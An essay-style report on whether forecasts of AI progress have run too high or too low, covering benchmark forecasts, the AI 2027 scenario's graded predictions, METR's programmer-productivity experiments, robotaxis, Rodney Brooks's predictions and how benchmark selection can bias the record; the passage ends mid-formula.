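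This is a revision rather than a missed date, because April 2027 has not arrived. The median can also move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think that the event has the same chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened already, and that their median in August 2025 was 20 months away. If 11 months then pass without the event, the median is still 20 months away, so the date has moved 11 months later. On this assumption, only about five of the 16 months need another explanation. The forecasters would have given the event a nearly one in three chance of happening during those 11 months, so the fact that it didn't is only weak evidence about whether they were biased.

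The question's wording probably explains some of the rest. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reading would disqualify it however good it is at mathematics. AI companies also have little reason to have their models spend up to 100 hours on a 1984 video game. A system might therefore have the required abilities for years before anyone demonstrated them in the required form.

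Slow progress could still explain part of the delay for *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the median forecast was August 2028, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 30%, so AI systems were poor at learning unfamiliar games. *Montezuma's Revenge* should be easier because the web is full of descriptions of it. Until someone runs the test, no one can tell how much of the delay comes from the system and how much from the question. The delay is much weaker evidence about benchmark progress than the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where the exam, the score and the date were all fixed in advance.

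### Does it matter if the benchmark fell later?

People who think AI progress is underpredicted can reply that supposedly resistant benchmarks are usually solved soon afterwards. Some evidence supports this. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The record score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for much longer, but then rose from 33% to 87% within a year.

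But a forecast that missed its date is still wrong if the score is reached later. Almost any record score that was forecast too high will eventually be reached, but waiting can't correct a forecast that was too low. A tally that excused every overprediction that later came true would therefore show underprediction even among perfectly calibrated forecasters. The forecast of 64.6% on Humanity's Last Exam counts as too high for the end of 2025, even though a system with tools reached that score in April.

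Measured in time, the overprediction on Humanity's Last Exam is so far much smaller than the best-known underprediction, in which Hypermind's forecasters expected Minerva's score on MATH about three years too late. If scores with tools count, the first Metaculus median for Humanity's Last Exam was a little over three months early. If they don't, the paper's prediction of 50% was at least four months early, because Scale AI's best score was still below that in May 2026.

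The 2025 results are good evidence against predicting that a new benchmark will be saturated within a year just because earlier ones were saturated quickly. A forecast based on the typical two years would have been January 2027, not December 2025. But scores rose by about 8 points without tools and by more than 11 with them over the next few months, so the miss is weak evidence that AI systems had reached a lasting obstacle.

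## Have AI agents fallen short of forecasts?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A chatbot might explain how to fix a bug, while an agent would find the faulty file, edit it and run the tests. Some of the clearest claims that AI has progressed more slowly than predicted are about agents.

Many of those claims refer to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research and develop superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. It also contains dated, numerical predictions, including two for agents' benchmark scores in "mid-2025". A co-author later said this meant the end of August, but conceded that readers could naturally take it to mean the middle of the year.

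### The two benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | Best score when *AI 2027* came out | Forecast for August 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 62–72%, depending on the rules | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 38% | 65% | 45% in mid-July, 62% on 29 September |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". AI 2027's forecast was 10.5 points too high, and AI Digest's respondents also forecast too high for the end of the year. Readers of *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) suggested other scores that might count, including 80.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 when it made several attempts at each problem, but none reached the forecast 85%. One reader noted that models might have seen some of the problems in training, but that would raise their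 scores, so it can't explain the shortfall.

The forecast looks less reckless given the trend at the time, because extending that trend would have led to almost the same error. With one attempt per problem, successive versions of Claude Sonnet had improved from 33.4% in June 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025, or about 3.6 points a month. At that rate, the score would have reached 84% by the end of August.

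On OSWorld, agents were only about a month behind the *AI 2027* forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September. Four days later, a system that gave GPT-5 ten attempts at each task scored 70%, the level *AI 2027* had given for a typical skilled person. By the end of the year, the record was well above the AI Digest survey's median forecast, so the survey had underestimated progress on the same benchmark where *AI 2027* had overestimated it. Neither comparison is exact, because OSWorld's tasks changed in July.

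*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* appeared in mid-July, when the OSWorld record was 20 points below the forecast. It suggested that agents might take twice as long as predicted to reach the scenario's OSWorld and SWE-bench targets. The same delay across the whole scenario would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029, although the post called this highly speculative. Agents reached the OSWorld target less than three months later, but the SWE-bench record was still below its target at the end of December. Checking a forecast before its date can exaggerate overprediction as well as underprediction.

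### What "65% of the pace" means

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. It gave each prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

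*AI 2027* describes a period of explosive AI progress that begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. If the rest of the scenario also unfolds at 65% of the predicted pace, that period would begin after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would begin in mid-2028.

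The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages across categories, such as revenue or computing power, gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. That is reasonable, but it means the 65% covers much more than agents.

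The measured pace of progress also depends on the starting score. The grading used 72% as the best SWE-bench Verified score when *AI 2027* came out. Reaching the predicted 85% from there required a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5, about a fifth as much. But the 72% may be OpenAI's best-of-five score from December 2024, which was close to that figure. Starting from Claude's single-attempt score of 62.3%, the gain was 12.2 points out of a predicted 22.7, or about half. The final score of 74.5% was 10.5 points below the forecast in either case, so the size of the miss is a more reliable measure here than the pace.

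The AI Futures Project shared a graph, which contained an error, of how METR's time horizon at 80% reliability would grow. Actual growth was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. It was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's April 2025 model, counting only runs that matched the scenario's dates. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast. The 1.04 suggests that the underlying model was about right, although choosing the comparison run after seeing the results could make the model look more accurate than it was.

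One prediction came out slightly too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade from 65% to 75% that August. They estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed and used 75% as a single figure. But they had dropped the predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase partly reflects a different set of predictions and is not by itself evidence that AI sped up.

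The February grade was especially low for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI software development. *AI 2027* predicted that this work would go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team explained that uplift scored only 17% mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. They had assumed that AI was already speeding programmers up considerably in early 2025, but METR then published an experiment that found the opposite.

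### METR's experiment with experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

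Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

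The outcome was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −50% means that jobs took half as long with AI. The researchers estimated S with a regression that adjusted for how difficult each programmer had expected the job to be. They also gave economists and machine-learning experts details of the projects and the study design, and asked them to predict the result.

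| Source | Change in completion time | Minutes for a 100-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

AI made the programmers slower, and their tasks took almost twice as long as the experts' forecasts implied. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so even the smallest slowdown in that range was far from what any group had expected.

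These forecasts were about usefulness rather than benchmark scores, and an agent can do well on one without doing well on the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which also come from real open-source projects. But automated tests grade the benchmark answers, while in METR's experiment another programmer usually reviewed the work, and time spent on requested changes counted too. Becker and colleagues add that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and need little background knowledge, whereas the programmers in the experiment knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from AI help.

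The experts may have relied on earlier experiments, most of which had found that AI made programmers faster. In one, programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server, a common exercise that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Inexperience with the tools is an obvious candidate, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. The researchers couldn't rule out that the experiment itself affected the result, but the slowdown persisted when they analysed the data in other ways.

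This is strong evidence that people overestimated how useful AI was to these programmers in early 2025. It is weaker evidence of a general bias, because all three groups forecast the same experiment. Becker and colleagues also caution against applying its result to programmers elsewhere or to later models.

### Later results and missing volunteers

METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimated a cut of only 4%, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase.

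Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. These were the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One programmer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

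Some programmers also found it harder to say how long each job had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a poor guide to AI's real effect and that it would have to redesign the study.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing jobs and people mattered. It found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the jobs and programmers, and about 20% overall with assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects. If that is roughly right, even late-2025 tools saved these programmers less time than the economists and machine-learning experts had expected from earlier ones. By then, however, the returning programmers were close to the 24% saving they and their colleagues had forecast, less than a year late.

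METR has since also asked people how much time AI saves them, which avoids having to find volunteers to work without it. The survey covered AI use around March 2026, but METR (2026) warns that people have difficulty answering complicated numerical questions accurately. Their errors can be large, as in the first experiment, where the programmers still believed after finishing their tasks that AI had made them about 20% faster.

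### What companies expected

*AI 2027*, known for predicting rapid progress, made fairly modest predictions about agents in 2025. It predicted that they would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that computer-using assistants would struggle to attract users. The AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly correct. *AI 2027* also predicted that people would give coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs, which the project thinks did not happen on an especially large scale. Specialised coding agents nevertheless found many paying customers. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

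Expectations rose further in 2026. In January, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was starting to see one talented person complete projects that once needed big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, reported that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mainly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users' output had risen 80% in a year. These figures may overstate productivity gains, because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing useful work. For this reason, Becker and colleagues fixed the list of jobs before assigning them.

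By July, Zuckerberg was less satisfied. Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* describes a recording of a 2 July staff meeting where he admitted shortcomings in a sweeping restructuring of the company. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* quotes him as saying that agent development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected".

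Technology executives rarely admit that they expected too much, as Zuckerberg did, but his admission is weak evidence about agents in general. He gave no figure to compare with a result. Progress could also have continued at its usual rate, since he complained that it had not accelerated. And The Next Web interpreted his remark as being about Meta's own agents, which may have lagged behind competitors'.

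### Forecasts of agents that were too low

Several professional forecasters found in 2026 that they had underestimated AI agents' progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that agents' programming ability had grown faster than expected over the previous three to five months. It revised the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also moved one of his median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed that spring, expected time horizons to grow even more slowly than the earlier 5.5-month estimate implied.

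A larger surprise came in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much its own AI was speeding up its work. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, these estimates would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, the scenario's prediction of that contribution had been among its worst-graded.

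Few forecasters had expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, also by thezvi, reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to benchmark trends and other measures accelerating as they did.

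But outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

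The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, which doesn't suggest that it consistently underpredicts progress. It pushed back its expected dates for advanced AI during 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026, slightly further in August and much further in November.

### Is the shortfall in benchmark scores or in practical use?

Agents' clearest benchmark shortfall is on SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* and respondents to the AI Digest survey both overpredicted scores for the same year. Agents also reached the *AI 2027* target for OSWorld slightly late, but they did much better on Cybench than survey respondents expected. By 2026, METR's time horizon was rising faster than most forecasters had predicted. These results don't fit a general tendency to overpredict agents' scores.

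The larger error was about practical use. In early 2025, economists, AI experts and experienced programmers all expected agents to save a good deal of time on real projects, but in METR's experiment agents slowed the work down. That experiment only tested skilled people working on code they knew well, though. Over the same year, customers paid AI companies more than either *AI 2027* or the survey had forecast, which would be odd if agents and chatbots were of little use to most people.

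Agents' scores can overstate their usefulness partly because benchmarks favour work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, agents will have an even chance of completing some software jobs that would take a person years or even decades, but only jobs that need few new ideas and whose results a computer can easily check. Even among those jobs, it predicts that agents will reach 90% reliability only on ones that would take a person hours or days. An agent that succeeds half the time is much less useful to someone who must check every result by hand, as METR's programmers had to.

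The gap in usefulness may also have been temporary. METR's second experiment points to time savings by late 2025. Its estimate for Anthropic suggests that forecasts of usefulness in 2026 were too low, at least inside one leading AI company. But that estimate measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, so it cannot show how much agents help with work that is harder to check.

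## Have robots and self-driving cars fallen short of forecasts?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has for years republished a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that none has come true, even late.

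If each date had been an honest median and the predictions had been independent, the chance of all 18 being too early would have been about 1 in 262,000. But the companies faced the same technical problems, so their predictions weren't independent, and the list is closer to a single very large overprediction. Brooks also judges strictly, and doesn't consider a taxi service truly self-driving if its cars can ask remote staff for help. A more lenient judge might count some of the predictions as late rather than unfulfilled.

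Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has been predicting when Teslas would drive themselves since at least 2013. In April 2019, he said that more than a million driverless taxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene.

Musk's later targets were smaller and nearer, but Tesla missed those too. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Austin would have 500 robotaxis by the end of the year, and a month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60. He also wanted to start services in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of those cities in time. By November 2026, it was running cars without a human supervisor in Miami, Dallas and Houston, but not in the other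 three.

Tesla expanded much faster in 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that the company had 42 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars in late May and 1,302 on 10 November, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. The November figure is still about 0.1% of the million Musk had forecast for 2020.

Forecasters with no cars to sell were also too optimistic at first, but they corrected themselves. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) analysed a year-long contest with nearly 1,600 forecasters. The crowd initially expected progress on six of the eight questions about self-driving cars, and later turned pessimistic on five of those six. Five of the eight questions resolved against progress. But few of the eight tested driving ability directly.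 One asked how many companies would hold Californian permits for driverless testing by July 2018, and the answer was none.

In its worst miss on self-driving cars, the crowd instead underestimated progress. It gave only a 15% chance that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, would launch a driverless service open to the public by July 2018. The organisers resolved the question as yes that March. This was generous, since Waymo didn't offer the general public rides with nobody at the wheel until October 2020. The 15% forecast was therefore better than it looks.

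### One city or anywhere

Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends on where they are supposed to work. In the car industry's terms, a Level 4 car needs no human driver within a set area and under set conditions, while a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Musk was predicting roughly Level 5, and Brooks notes that no company claims to have reached it.

Level 4 taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo operated in four metropolitan areas in May 2025 (Good Judgment Open, *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One*, 2025) and in 13 by September 2026 (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

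Waymo's cars still need some help from remote staff, who can, for example, tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or turn left instead of right. Brooks writes that this is believed to happen every few miles. It appears much rarer in the Californian figures, at about four assisted stops per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles, though these may not include advice that staff give without the car stopping. For passengers, the service is driverless, even if it falls short of what companies promised.

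A privately owned car that can drive itself anywhere is further off. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy its two-seat robotaxi for personal use. Tesla plans to make the first deliveries in December 2026, only in the five Texas cities where its taxis already run.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. For most, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. For a few, he also gave a year by which it would happen. He predicted that other things would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

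A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2058, and only faster progress can prove it wrong. Just one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars includes a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks this is in danger of failing. His record can therefore show whether progress was faster than a sceptic thought possible, but it is little evidence of whether he expected too much.

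| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo has offered something very similar in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operates in 13 metropolitan areas |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | None, according to Brooks |
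| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration, according to Brooks |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress, according to Brooks |

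Brooks's clearest miss is the San Francisco taxi service, which he says arrived "8 years earlier than I predicted". He labels it "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain error. He uses that category for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on human help behind the scenes. He has a point, since on about two dozen Waymo rides he took in 2025, the cars chose where to pick him up and rarely stopped right at his house. But he introduced the category in January 2025, after the service had appeared. Most people would say he underestimated how soon driverless taxis would work in one city.

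Brooks thinks his predictions held up well and were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks (2026) scored seven more predictions before their dates had arrived. He conceded that he had been too optimistic in predicting that tourists would be making short trips to space more than once a week by 2026. The other six were that something would happen no earlier than 2027 or 2028, and he marked them correct. Marking them early is risky, because the events could still happen before those dates.

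One of those six was the prediction about 50 cities. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would finish 2026 in about ten cities and could not expand to 50 in a year. He is probably right, but perhaps by a smaller margin than he thinks. Waymo had passed ten metropolitan areas by September, and one area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities. The Phoenix area, for example, includes Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler.

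### What forecasters expect of robotaxis now

Cars with Level 4 or higher autonomy provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that share to reach 7.3% in 2027, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

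The two forecasts for 2027 amount to different rates of growth:

- Mayland: 0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%, a doubling every year
- Median expert: 0.27% × 3³ = 7.3%, a tripling every year

Waymo's fleet has so far grown at about Mayland's rate. Estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 add up to 1,836 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports about 4,000 in October 2026. At that rate, the fleet almost doubles every year. Trips may be growing more slowly. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and nearly half the third-quarter miles were without a passenger.

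Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026, but even that might not be enough to meet the experts' forecast. When the US had just over 1,500 robotaxis, Goldman Sachs estimated that 35,000 would have about 8% of the ride-hailing market in 2030. At that ratio, 20,000 cars would have less than 5%, and Waymo would have that many only at the end of the year. Tesla's cars would add to the total, and each car would have a larger share if the market is smaller in 2027 than in 2030. Still, the experts' median looks too high and Mayland's forecast looks closer.

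If Waymo carries out its plan, however, it alone would be more than halfway to the bank's forecast of 35,000 with three years left, so that forecast may prove too low. The same expansion could still fall short of another forecast.

### Humanoid and household robots

Company heads have made similar promises about humanoid robots. In January 2025, Musk said he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year and have them doing useful work. In April 2026, Tesla was still installing the production lines, so it had probably built far fewer. Brooks cites the head of another company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That forecast can still come true, but Brooks argues that no technology has ever spread so fast. He also notes that the companies' current plans for homes involve a person controlling the robot remotely.

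Others in the industry are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which several heads of robot companies called humanoids overhyped and not yet useful for most work. Some company heads expected too much, and so did AI researchers, whose survey forecasts placed physical milestones too early.

Robots have improved very quickly at some physical feats. SBS (2026) reports that two machines at a robot games in 2026 beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds, though they stopped by running into a thick mat. The winner a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. These times show underprediction only if someone had forecast slower ones, and sprinting on a track is poor evidence about robots' ability to do housework.

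A list of chores provides better evidence. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged other developers to a "Humanoid Olympics" of household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold versions of each event. For laundry, a robot had to fold an inside-out T-shirt for bronze, turn a sock inside out for silver and hang up a man's dress shirt for gold. In the hardest door event, it had to pull open a self-closing door and get through before it shut. Holson argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that videos of robots folding laundry were misleading, because folding happened to suit existing methods and general-purpose robots would need new ones.

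Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, took up the challenge. Its robot completed 11 of the 15 tasks within three months, including washing a window and spreading peanut butter, according to Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*, a summary of an interview with Holson. He had expected the tasks to take years and called the result "wild".

Holson gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate an outcome percentile. He thought at least one bronze task was probably possible with existing methods, but he is an expert who clearly expected slower progress, and he published the tasks in advance. He also thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The results don't settle that forecast, because a robot that completes a chore for a challenge may still fail too often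 to be useful at home.

They do count somewhat against Brooks's January 2026 judgment that learning methods had failed to speed up progress on dexterous hands. But Brooks was writing about hands with several jointed fingers, and his prediction concerns products people can buy rather than demonstrations.

### Do the difficulties of physical work explain the overpredictions?

Language models learn from vast amounts of existing text, while robot developers have to collect much of their data with real machines. Brooks thinks that humanoid companies are also collecting the wrong data and that their training methods largely ignore forces and inertia. But a shortage of data doesn't explain Tesla's missed dates very well. Its customers' cars could gather driving data on a far larger scale than Waymo's fleet. Yet in September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven a million miles without supervision, compared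 with more than 200 million for Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

Regulation has also slowed self-driving cars. Brooks thinks Tesla couldn't get permits for the cities it had named for 2025. In *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales*, Goldman Sachs blames technology and regulation for higher levels of automation arriving more slowly than it forecast in 2022. But Tesla and Waymo face the same state rules in Austin, where city officials counted about 50 Teslas and more than 250 Waymos, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Regulation can't easily explain why Tesla had a tenth as many cars there as Musk had forecast for the previous December.

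The need for reliability explains more. A system that needed help on 4% of problems would nearly saturate most benchmarks, but a taxi company whose cars need help on 4% of rides has to keep staff ready to answer. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 unlit signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Mistakes also matter less on benchmarks. Minerva could attempt a maths problem many times and give its most common answer, while a car has one attempt at each intersection.

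Trials of robots and self-driving cars are slow and costly because a failed attempt can injure someone. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents and didn't return to them until the end of July.

Most forecasts about robots and cars concern products in everyday use, whereas forecasts about language models often concern test scores. Comparing the two sets of forecasts therefore exaggerates how much it matters whether a task is physical or digital. Software agents, too, scored well on benchmarks before they saved experienced programmers any time.

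These difficulties explain why progress has been slow, but a forecaster who allowed for them would not have been too optimistic. Company heads have reasons to play them down, because an early date can attract investors and customers. All 18 executive predictions were too early, while Brooks, Holson and the crowd in the 2017–18 contest each underestimated progress on at least one important question. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes warehouse robots that compete for some of the work humanoids are supposed to do.

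But financial interest can't be the whole explanation. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't sell robotaxis, and their forecast for 2027 still looks too high. Mayland suspects they expected self-driving cars to spread as quickly as AI was improving, and didn't allow enough time for building the cars and satisfying regulators in each city.

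## Does the choice of benchmarks and questions tilt the record?

For every forecast discussed so far, someone chose the benchmark or milestone and someone measured the outcome. Those choices can make even an unbiased forecaster appear to expect too little progress. If they push results towards the top of a calibrated forecaster's distributions, the forecaster will look biased, and adding more questions of the same kind won't correct this. If they favour neither direction but make the questions less independent, the record is weaker evidence of bias because it could easily be lopsided by chance.

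### Benchmarks that researchers abandon

Few benchmarks attract enough attention for anyone to forecast their scores. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks, using results from the public database Papers With Code. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

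To study how scores rise, the researchers kept the 654 benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over a year or more, about one in six. Some benchmarks use several measures, so these gave 1,079 curves, which a program grouped by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

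An early plateau doesn't always mean that AI systems reached the top of the scale. The researchers rescaled each curve to its lowest and highest results, so a benchmark that stalled at 40% looks the same as one that reached 99%. Scores can also stop rising because people lose interest in a benchmark. The researchers estimated that the database held only about a third of published records, so some later gains may be missing.

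Suppose a forecaster knows these shares but can't tell which shape a new benchmark will follow, and that late bursts bring the largest gains. In a calibrated forecast, the bursts will fall in the top 22% of the distribution. Anyone who later examines only the benchmarks with bursts will find that outcomes averaged about the 89th percentile, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the general problem with a supermarket that questions its sales forecasts only when the strawberries run out by midday. On those days the forecasts look too low, even if they are calibrated over the whole year.

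Abandoned benchmarks create a false bias if the outcome affects which benchmarks someone counts. Hypermind and AI Digest avoided this by choosing benchmarks in advance and counting every result, so an abandoned benchmark keeps its old record and counts as slow progress. The bias would return if the organisers cancelled questions because nobody had published a new score.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

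AI companies also choose which benchmarks to report. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks in them. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and recent scores for several models. They also considered widely cited benchmarks from research papers and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages, so the final 60 do not all come from the 190.

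The five-report rule could distort the sample in either direction. Companies may not report a benchmark on which their models make no progress, but they may also drop one that their models solve within months.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are near its ceiling. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

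index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ (standard error of the difference)

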